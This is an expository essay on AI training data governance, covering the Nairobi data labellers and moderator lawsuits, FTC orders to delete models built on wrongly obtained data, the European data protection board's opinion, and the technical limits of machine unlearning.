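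The case did force some accountability. Anyone can search the settlement website to see whether a book is on the list. But the list covers what Anthropic downloaded, not what it trained on, so an author still can't look up which models used her book. During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into various training sets and then took it back. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company.

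The Cali decision is closer to custody because it treats money as one duty among several. The scheme generally excludes data covered by terms agreed when the original sample was collected, so a contribution doesn't override a community's restrictions. The decision also calls for public databases to record the country of origin where they know it, and to take the CARE principles into account. A certificate settles only the money a company owes for a year. Whether anyone will enforce the other duties is as uncertain as whether companies will pay.

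Payment also doesn't help people who are in the data but did not supply it. If the developer paid the nurse $3,000 for her interview, that would be more than the law requires, but her colleague would get nothing. He would probably rather have the passage about his drinking removed.

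## Data workers and what developers owe them

Anthropic is paying authors for books they wrote for other reasons. Developers also pay data workers to produce data for them, and the workers' judgment becomes part of a model much as an author's prose does. The workers know they are working for somebody, but their payslips often name a contractor instead of the developer.

### What data workers do

Some data workers receive a prompt, such as a question about a rash, and write the reply a good assistant would give. The developer then trains its model to predict that reply word by word, using the same penalty for wrong predictions as when it trains on web pages.

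A worker who ranks answers reads two replies from the model, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score *r*. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

P(worker prefers A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that workers will pick A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so the tastes of a fairly small group of workers can affect what millions of users read.

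Other workers outline objects in pictures, transcribe recordings or sort harmful text into categories. A developer can use the sorted text to train a detector, software that estimates whether a new passage contains harmful content such as a threat of violence. The detector can block such passages in a chatbot's answers and help remove them from later training sets, but workers must first read the harmful examples used to train it.

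### Labelling for OpenAI in Nairobi

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

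Sama disputed much of what the investigation found about their conditions:

| | TIME's findings | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | about $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Working without a break, a labeller would have had just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words, which a worker labelling 250 would have had to skim. Labellers also sometimes needed time to think. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when a character's consent became ambiguous partway through, but Perrigo found no record of a reply.

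Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The lowest hourly pay Perrigo found was $1.32, below the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that this rate also covered its offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. An outsourcing company does have such costs, but at $12.50 an hour Sama could have paid workers a good deal more than $1.32.

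All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Accounts from four of about 36 workers can't show how common such harm was, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. The evidence on pay is stronger because some of it comes from payslips.

OpenAI answered that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and see a counsellor one-on-one, and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content. OpenAI seems to have relied on Sama for all this much as UK Biobank relied on hospitals to control their logins.

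Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the project started. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it never wanted such images and had not opened them.

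### The moderators' cases against Meta

Sama's Nairobi office also reviewed posts for Facebook, which Meta owns. Its moderators decided whether reported videos and pictures should stay online. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022 over working conditions. He alleged that the work was forced labour because Sama's job advertisements had not warned applicants what they would see. He also alleged interference with a union.

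Sama announced in January 2023 that it would not renew its moderation contract with Facebook. In March, a group of moderators, which later grew to more than 180, brought a second case over their dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta argued in both cases that it could not be sued in Kenya, and in the second case it also argued that it did not employ the moderators.

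The Kenyan judges mostly disagreed with Meta. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* recounts that in June 2023 a labour court judge treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, and ordered the company to provide psychiatric care. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* reports that the judge called Meta the owner of both the "digital work" and the "digital workplace". These were interim orders, so they did not settle who employed the moderators. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go to trial.

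The cases have moved slowly since. The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April, Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the court had ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination and had refused to throw out Motaung's amended claim, but had not yet set a hearing date. The dispute continued in November, when Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing.

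The moderators' medical evidence covers more people than TIME's four interviews. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, quotes an affidavit by the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, who examined 140 of the moderators. He found many still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work. The moderators attribute post-traumatic stress disorder and depression to what they watched. But Kanyanya examined people who were suing, so his results don't show how common these conditions are among moderators in general. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say workplace professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

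In a newer lawsuit that concerns AI training more directly, 30 former Sama workers say they labelled images and audio for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One says that everything he received on his first day was sexual, which was not in his job description. The group wants about $28 million and a ruling that their confidentiality agreements are void.

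By the time they sued, most of that work was gone. Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by the labour rights group Equidem, accuses Meta of cutting ties to evade accountability. The timing fits the accusation, but companies drop contractors for many reasons.

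### Why custody is the wrong basis for wages and safety

The labellers in Nairobi made their labels for OpenAI to use and did not expect them back, so it is hard to say what OpenAI was holding for them. If OpenAI had deleted every label, Sama would still have owed the workers their wages, and one worker would still have had recurring visions.

A trustee's duty of loyalty also fits data workers poorly, because an employer may profit from its staff and bargain with them over pay, as long as it pays what it agreed, keeps them reasonably safe and obeys the law on wages, hours and dismissal. Employment law has specific rules on these matters that custody lacks. The Kenyan judge placed duties on Meta because it owned and controlled the place where the moderators worked, so he did not need the idea of custody.

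Employment law works less well when the work crosses several borders. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit PersonalData.io mapped the flow of data from workers in 39 African countries. The data passed through subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A country that enforces its labour law strictly may lose the work to one that doesn't.

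*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to Kenya's president. In a petition described by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 tech workers say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They asked a court to stop parliament from considering a bill that, in their view, favoured technology companies over workers.

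Supply-chain duties would make developers answerable for how their suppliers treat data workers. Equidem argues that Meta and Sama should bear responsibility in proportion to the control each actually has, and that voluntary commitments have failed. It wants governments to apply laws such as the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which will require large companies to look for and address abuses among their suppliers. The EU has postponed the directive, so no company has to comply yet.

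A developer could put much of this into its contracts now. If OpenAI had required Sama to pass on a third of the $12.50 as take-home pay, every labeller would have earned about $4.17 an hour, more than anyone on the project earned according to either side. OpenAI could also have capped the number of passages per shift and paid for counsellors who did not report to Sama. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended local pay levels by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". That concern might justify caution in setting wages across a whole city, but it is a weak reason to underpay three dozen people for reading about child abuse.

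### Records about the workers

The idea of custody fits records of the worker herself much better. To hire and supervise her, a company may copy her identity card, scan her face, record her screen and log how long she spends on each task. She can hardly refuse because she needs the job, and she can't see what happens to the records afterwards.

The Kenyan cases include arguments of this kind. Motaung alleges a breach of privacy. Capital Business reports that Meta denied in an affidavit that the moderation system had surveillance features, a denial the moderators call misleading. In the newer lawsuit, Sama's former workers say they logged in from Nairobi but got notices placing them abroad, and they suspect the companies wanted to put themselves out of reach. A company network that sends traffic through Germany could produce the same notices. Either way, the workers couldn't tell where their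 records were or whose law applied to them.

A custodian of such records would delete a face scan after using it to confirm who was at the keyboard. It would let a worker see her error rate and correct it before anyone dismissed her over it, and it would keep employment records out of blacklists. NTV Kenya reports text messages in which Majorel's recruiters said they had been told not to hire Sama's current moderators. Anyone who passed on staff records to enforce such a ban would have been using them against the workers.

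Some laws already impose similar duties. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets people find out what an organisation holds about them and object to its use. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which bars labour platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it would not help a labeller in Nairobi.

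The idea of custody also applies to later uses of a worker's output that she was never told about, at least when the output contains something personal to her. Suppose a woman reads sentences aloud for a speech recognition project, and the developer later uses the recordings to build a synthetic voice. Her contract may give the developer ownership of the files, but she supplied her voice for a different purpose, and her friends may now hear it in insurance advertisements. The same applies, less strongly, to screen recordings that a developer collects to check quality and then uses to train software to do her job. She has little reason to control later uses of a label that marks a sentence as a threat, because the label reveals almost nothing about her.

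Duties to the people in the data can conflict with duties to the workers who see it. Smart glasses film people who never agreed to appear in a training set, and a good custodian would forbid labellers to describe them to outsiders. But according to Muthoni, the agreements that the 30 workers signed never expire and bar them from disclosing any information, while an exit form bars them from talking about the company for five years. Forbidding workers to tell a doctor or labour inspector about their hours and the kind of material they watch does not protect the people in the videos. A developer could keep the footage confidential and leave workers free to talk about their conditions.

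### Guardianship or bargaining power

Some critics would call it paternalistic to apply a single idea of custody to both data and people. Unlike a photograph, which somebody has to look after, workers can negotiate, and many have asked for the power to do so. Jacobin's *Kenyan Courts Keep Telling Meta to Let Workers Unionize* (2024) reports that Meta's subcontractors fired people who tried to form a union. More recently, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the places where they work, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

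The end of the OpenAI project illustrates what these critics object to. One labeller told Perrigo that managers had said Sama no longer wanted to expose its employees to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the worker said. Most of the team moved to jobs without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. For a junior labeller, the bonus had been more than a quarter of basic pay and bonus combined. Sama may well have been right to stop, but it protected the workers from the material at their expense. If they had been able to bargain, they might have asked for shorter shifts, better counselling and the right to change teams without a pay cut.

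The moderators had their own reasons for doing the work and were not simply victims waiting for protection. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, which describes their court papers, reports that they thought the work mattered because it kept such images from children and the families of the dead. They also came from poor backgrounds and needed the money.

That need for money is the main problem with relying on bargaining alone. Computer Weekly attributes Nairobi's growth as an outsourcing centre partly to high unemployment among educated young people, who can't easily turn down a bad offer. A union at Sama could have won a good agreement and still lost 1,108 jobs when Meta left. Workers therefore also need legal minimums that no contractor can undercut. A minimum wage overrides the choice of someone who would accept less, but few workers resent it as guardianship, and the moderators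 themselves are demanding psychiatric care.

The objection is strong against a developer that appoints itself guardian of its workforce, because a developer answers to its investors, unlike Te Hiku's guardians, who answer to the tribes whose speech they hold. The objection is weaker against custody of workers' records, because a right to see a file or refuse a new use of it gives the worker something to bargain with. A union could collect its members' requests and send them together, as Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees would. Several hundred people asking on the same day what their screen recordings are for would be harder to ignore than one labeller who needs her contract renewed.

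## Orders to delete models built on wrongly obtained data

Data workers and other contributors can ask a developer to stop using their data, and a regulator can require it to. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated books but kept its models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy both their models and the data used to build them. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", because to disgorge is to give up a wrongful gain.

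The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that breaks a promise in its privacy policy deceives its customers, whoever owns the data. The FTC can therefore hold a company to the terms on which it collected people's data without calling the company a custodian. Many of these cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order without admitting the allegations.

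### Everalbum's face recognition

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos online. In February 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to organise them. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but it switched the feature on for everyone outside three American states and the EU, and they could not turn it off. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

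Everalbum then used the photos as training data. The FTC alleged in its complaint that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four new datasets for developing its own face recognition software.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces, unless the users had expressly consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. That wording applies regardless of how much the users' photos contributed to a model.

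Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report after a year. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* says the FTC agreed to make the compliance report public after a privacy group asked. The order runs for at least 20 years, during which FTC staff may demand records, interview willing employees and pose as customers. But it does not require an outside expert to check that the models are gone.

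The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the FTC's order against Everalbum was the first to require the deletion of intellectual property developed from data obtained in breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, although a 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had also covered algorithms. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called the order a course correction because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on wrongly obtained data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* gives the example of Google and YouTube, which did not have to give up algorithms in a case over children's data and advertising.

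### Children's data at Kurbo

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight loss app for children as young as eight. The app recorded their food intake, activity, weight, names, email addresses and birth dates. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting such information from children under 13.

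The FTC alleged that the app's sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of users who had claimed to be over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. Kurbo also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it.

A federal court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. The companies had to delete data they had collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents now agreed to let them keep it, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and may keep data they later collect from children for no more than a year after a child last uses the app. As in Everalbum's case, they had to prove compliance with a sworn statement within 90 days, according to Pozza (2022), a lawyer's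 note on the settlement. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* stresses that this remedy, unlike earlier ones under the same law, stops companies from benefiting from the data later.

### Rite Aid's watch list

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It collected tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC found thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

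The people on Rite Aid's watch list had not given their pictures in return for a promise, so the FTC relied mainly on Section 5's ban on unfair practices rather than its ban on deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Rite Aid had also broken a 2010 order by failing to supervise the security of its contractors.

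In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to delete the photos and videos. Independent assessors would review its information security, and its chief executive would certify compliance every year. These checks were stricter than Everalbum's, though the assessors' job did not include confirming that the algorithms had been deleted.

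Deletion also served a different purpose in the Rite Aid case. Everalbum had gained a commercial product from its users' photos, while Rite Aid's software was harming people, and destroying it removed one cause of that harm.

### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

The FTC asked for much less in March 2026, when it settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of Clarifai, an AI company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 asking for large sets of users' photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave the company access to nearly three million photos, along with users' location and demographic information, although OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no agreement. When users later asked about it,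 OkCupid denied having released their information.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting OkCupid's privacy practices and requires them to submit reports and keep records, but it does not order anyone to delete photos or models. The law firm Venable's note *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the case as the first Section 5 privacy case under the FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, and says that, unlike many earlier orders, the order requires neither a compliance programme nor notice to users.

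Clarifai deleted the material anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data. By then it had kept the photos for more than eleven years. Nobody outside the company knows how long it used the models, or whether other models derived from them still exist.

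The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, probably because the case was about deception and Clarifai had made no promises to OkCupid's users. The Next Web's explanation, that Clarifai merely requested the photos, is weaker because that request started the affair.

### The European board's approach

In Europe, a controller has duties whether or not it has promised anything. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in December 2024, sets out a test for an anonymous model and advises national regulators on models built with unlawfully processed data. The measures it lists are fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of the unlawful part of a dataset. If erasing that part is impossible, a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as this is proportionate. Relevant factors include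 the risks to data subjects, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible.

The board then considers three situations. If a model still contains personal data and its developer keeps using it, the regulator should decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company uses the model, the regulator should consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, data protection law no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

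In the last situation, a developer could keep the commercial gain from breaking the law if its model revealed nobody's data. Regulators could still punish the original breach, and they should not take a developer's word that a model is anonymous. The European approach mainly protects people from what a model contains, whereas the order against Everalbum took away the company's gains. National rules can be stricter, and the opinion notes that Italian law forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

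### Removing one record from a model

Destroying a model is technically simple for a company that has every copy, since it deletes the files that contain the weights. Keeping the model while removing one person's data is much harder. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by comparison with a model that never used the data. For a record *x* and any possible set of weights *w*:

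P(train with *x*, then unlearn *x*, gives *w*) = P(train without *x* gives *w*)

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the order the software reads documents. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different weights, so an inspector cannot establish from the weights alone whether the developer trained on the nurse's interview. The best evidence is a reliable record of how the developer trained the model and on which files.

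Retraining from scratch without the record meets the definition, but a single training run for the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026).

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to get an exact result with less computation. The developer divides the data into separate portions called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their outputs by vote to produce each answer. With 20 equal shards, each record affects only one of the 20 models, so removing it means retraining one shard, about 5% of the work. The developer can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices and storing the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last version trained without the record.

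The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *K* requests fall at random among *S* shards and the developer handles them together, the average number of shards to retrain is:

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gains from sharding end at about three requests per shard, or about 60 requests in this 20-shard example. Even if each had only one repository, the 44 people who had left The Stack by the time of StarCoder would have affected about 18 of the 20 shards.

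The experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices in each. On a simple set of shopping records, the method handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. On pictures of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each small model had seen too few pictures. Starting from models already trained on other data cut this loss to about two points, but a developer could do that only if the earlier data contained nothing that had to be removed.

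A developer that knows which people are likely to withdraw can group their records. It might keep all its oral histories in one shard, so that repeated withdrawal requests from narrators affect only one small model.

### Why large language models are harder

A large language model learns grammar, facts and style from its whole dataset in one network. Twenty smaller models would each see a twentieth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer a question. Voting also works better for tasks such as labelling a picture than for writing a paragraph. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) introduced other ways to combine shard models because a majority vote did not suit most of its database tasks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops the method on image classifiers. Removing the nurse's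 transcript from one shard would also leave her words in another if that shard contained a local newspaper article that quoted her interview at length.

Developers of language models have therefore turned to approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights without meeting the exact definition. The simplest version reverses training on the unwanted text, changing the weights to raise the penalty −log *p* and so make those words less likely. It usually trains on other text at the same time to limit the damage. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to a topic.

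These methods often remove both too little and too much. Diamant and colleagues tried five of them on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. All five looked successful when the researchers questioned the models directly, but more determined attempts to extract the knowledge showed that several had mostly hidden it. The methods also damaged harmless knowledge of related subjects. On 100 safe biology questions close to the hazardous material, Llama-3-8B scored 100% before unlearning and between 26% and 48% afterwards. An AI model wrote these questions and no human expert checked them, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Removing one interview is also a narrower task than removing a branch of biology, so the results may not carry over.

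Tests on other material found similar problems. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that existing tests miss both facts that resurface when somebody rephrases the question and losses of unrelated knowledge. Their own method offers a better trade-off between the two failures. For models that handle both images and text, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that earlier tests relied on made-up facts added late in training. When they tested knowledge from the original training, some earlier conclusions no longer held.

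Even a perfect change to the weights might not be enough to get rid of the data. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of a model cannot show that data is gone from the whole system around it. The nurse's interview might remain in a search index or a chatbot's stored memory, or return with the next update.

A record is far easier to leave out before training than to remove afterward. The EDPB suggests that developers could wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have a chance to object. That would help the nurse only if she knew the developer had her interview.

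### When destroying a model goes too far

The best argument for destroying a model is that doing so removes the developer's reason to break the rules. Suppose a licence for some photographs costs $10 million, and a developer that takes them without permission has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. If a developer that is caught only has to pay for the licence, taking the photographs costs $2 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the licence to be cheaper. A developer that could lose its model has a good reason to check its data before training.

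An order to delete the model suits a company like Everalbum, which built narrow software partly from its own users' faces, but it suits a general chatbot much less well. If the nurse's transcript has 10,000 words and the training set has a trillion, her words make up one part in a hundred million. Her share of a $200 million training cost would be about $2. Under a rule covering any model developed "in part" from wrongly obtained data, a regulator could destroy the whole model because of her transcript.

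Users who had no part in the breach would bear much of the loss. A hospital might have spent a year testing a system built on the model, and a blind person might use it to read her mail. An order like Rite Aid's, which requires a company to have third parties delete their copies, may work for contractors the company can name, but not for anonymous people who have downloaded the weights. The developer's engineers would also keep what they had learned from building the first model, so they could build the second one faster.

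The EDPB's list of factors addresses proportion better than the phrase "in whole or in part" does, but it can favor developers of large, expensive models because cost and feasibility count against erasure. A company that mixes stolen records into an enormous dataset could be less likely to have to delete its model than one that trains a small model on the same records. Regulators can correct for this by judging proportion against all the data the developer wrongly obtained, since ten million medical records might justify destroying a chatbot even if one interview may not.

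### Other remedies

Making the developer give up its profits, as a trustee must, would leave the model running for its users. This remedy works best where a product makes money and depends heavily on one dataset.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so OkCupid paid nothing. WW paid because the children's privacy law provides for penalties. Fines are easier to calculate, but they go to the government, and a rich developer may treat them as a business expense.

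Audits could supply the evidence that sworn statements lack. An outside auditor with access to the developer's training records could compare the files used in each new run with a list of files the developer must exclude. The audit would fail if the developer falsified those records, but faking the logs of a large training run would involve more people than signing a false statement.

An order can tailor limits on use to the harm, as with Rite Aid's five-year ban. For a large model with a small amount of wrongful data, the most sensible order would probably require the developer to delete the files at once, block outputs that repeat them, keep the weights unpublished and retire the model by a set date. Developers replace their models often, so a one-year deadline might cost them fairly little and give users time to switch. For a narrow model built mainly on wrongful data, immediate destruction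 remains the better remedy.

### Who can sue if the regulator does not

All these orders depended on a regulator choosing to act. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5 or the American children's privacy law. In Europe, people can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation. The EDPB confirms that they can also ask for unlawfully processed data to be deleted, subject to the usual conditions. The nurse's colleague could use these rights if European law covered him, but proving what a model contains would be expensive for one person.

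A class action spreads that cost. Illinois has a biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue for fixed sums. According to the law firm Weil, Ever users brought a class action under it over the use of their photos to train face recognition software. The parties settled on 1 February 2021, within weeks of the FTC announcing its own case. Apart from copyright, few laws give people as clear a claim over text. The authors in Bartz benefited under copyright law from having registered their books.

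Someone who supplies data under a contract can enforce its terms. UK Biobank could therefore ban hospitals, while OkCupid had set no terms for Clarifai to break. Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, another law firm's guide, advises suppliers and developers to agree in advance which versions of a model may use the data, who owns the model, and what happens when the licence ends. It warns that a trained model usually keeps working after the licence ends, so a supplier that wants the model retired must require that in the contract. The nurse's university could insist on such a clause if a developer asked it for interviews.

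A public official can act for people who have neither a contract nor the money to sue. American attorneys general already enforce charitable trusts, and most can bring cases over unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2024) against NGL Labs, a messaging app company, lists the people of California as a plaintiff alongside the FTC, though that case was not about deleting a model.

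An attorney general who took up the nurse's case would have trouble showing deception, because the developer promised her nothing. Showing unfairness under a test like the FTC's would require proof of a substantial injury, which is hard because her interview was already public. Her colleague would have a better claim if a chatbot repeated the story of his drinking to an employer who then turned him down for a job.
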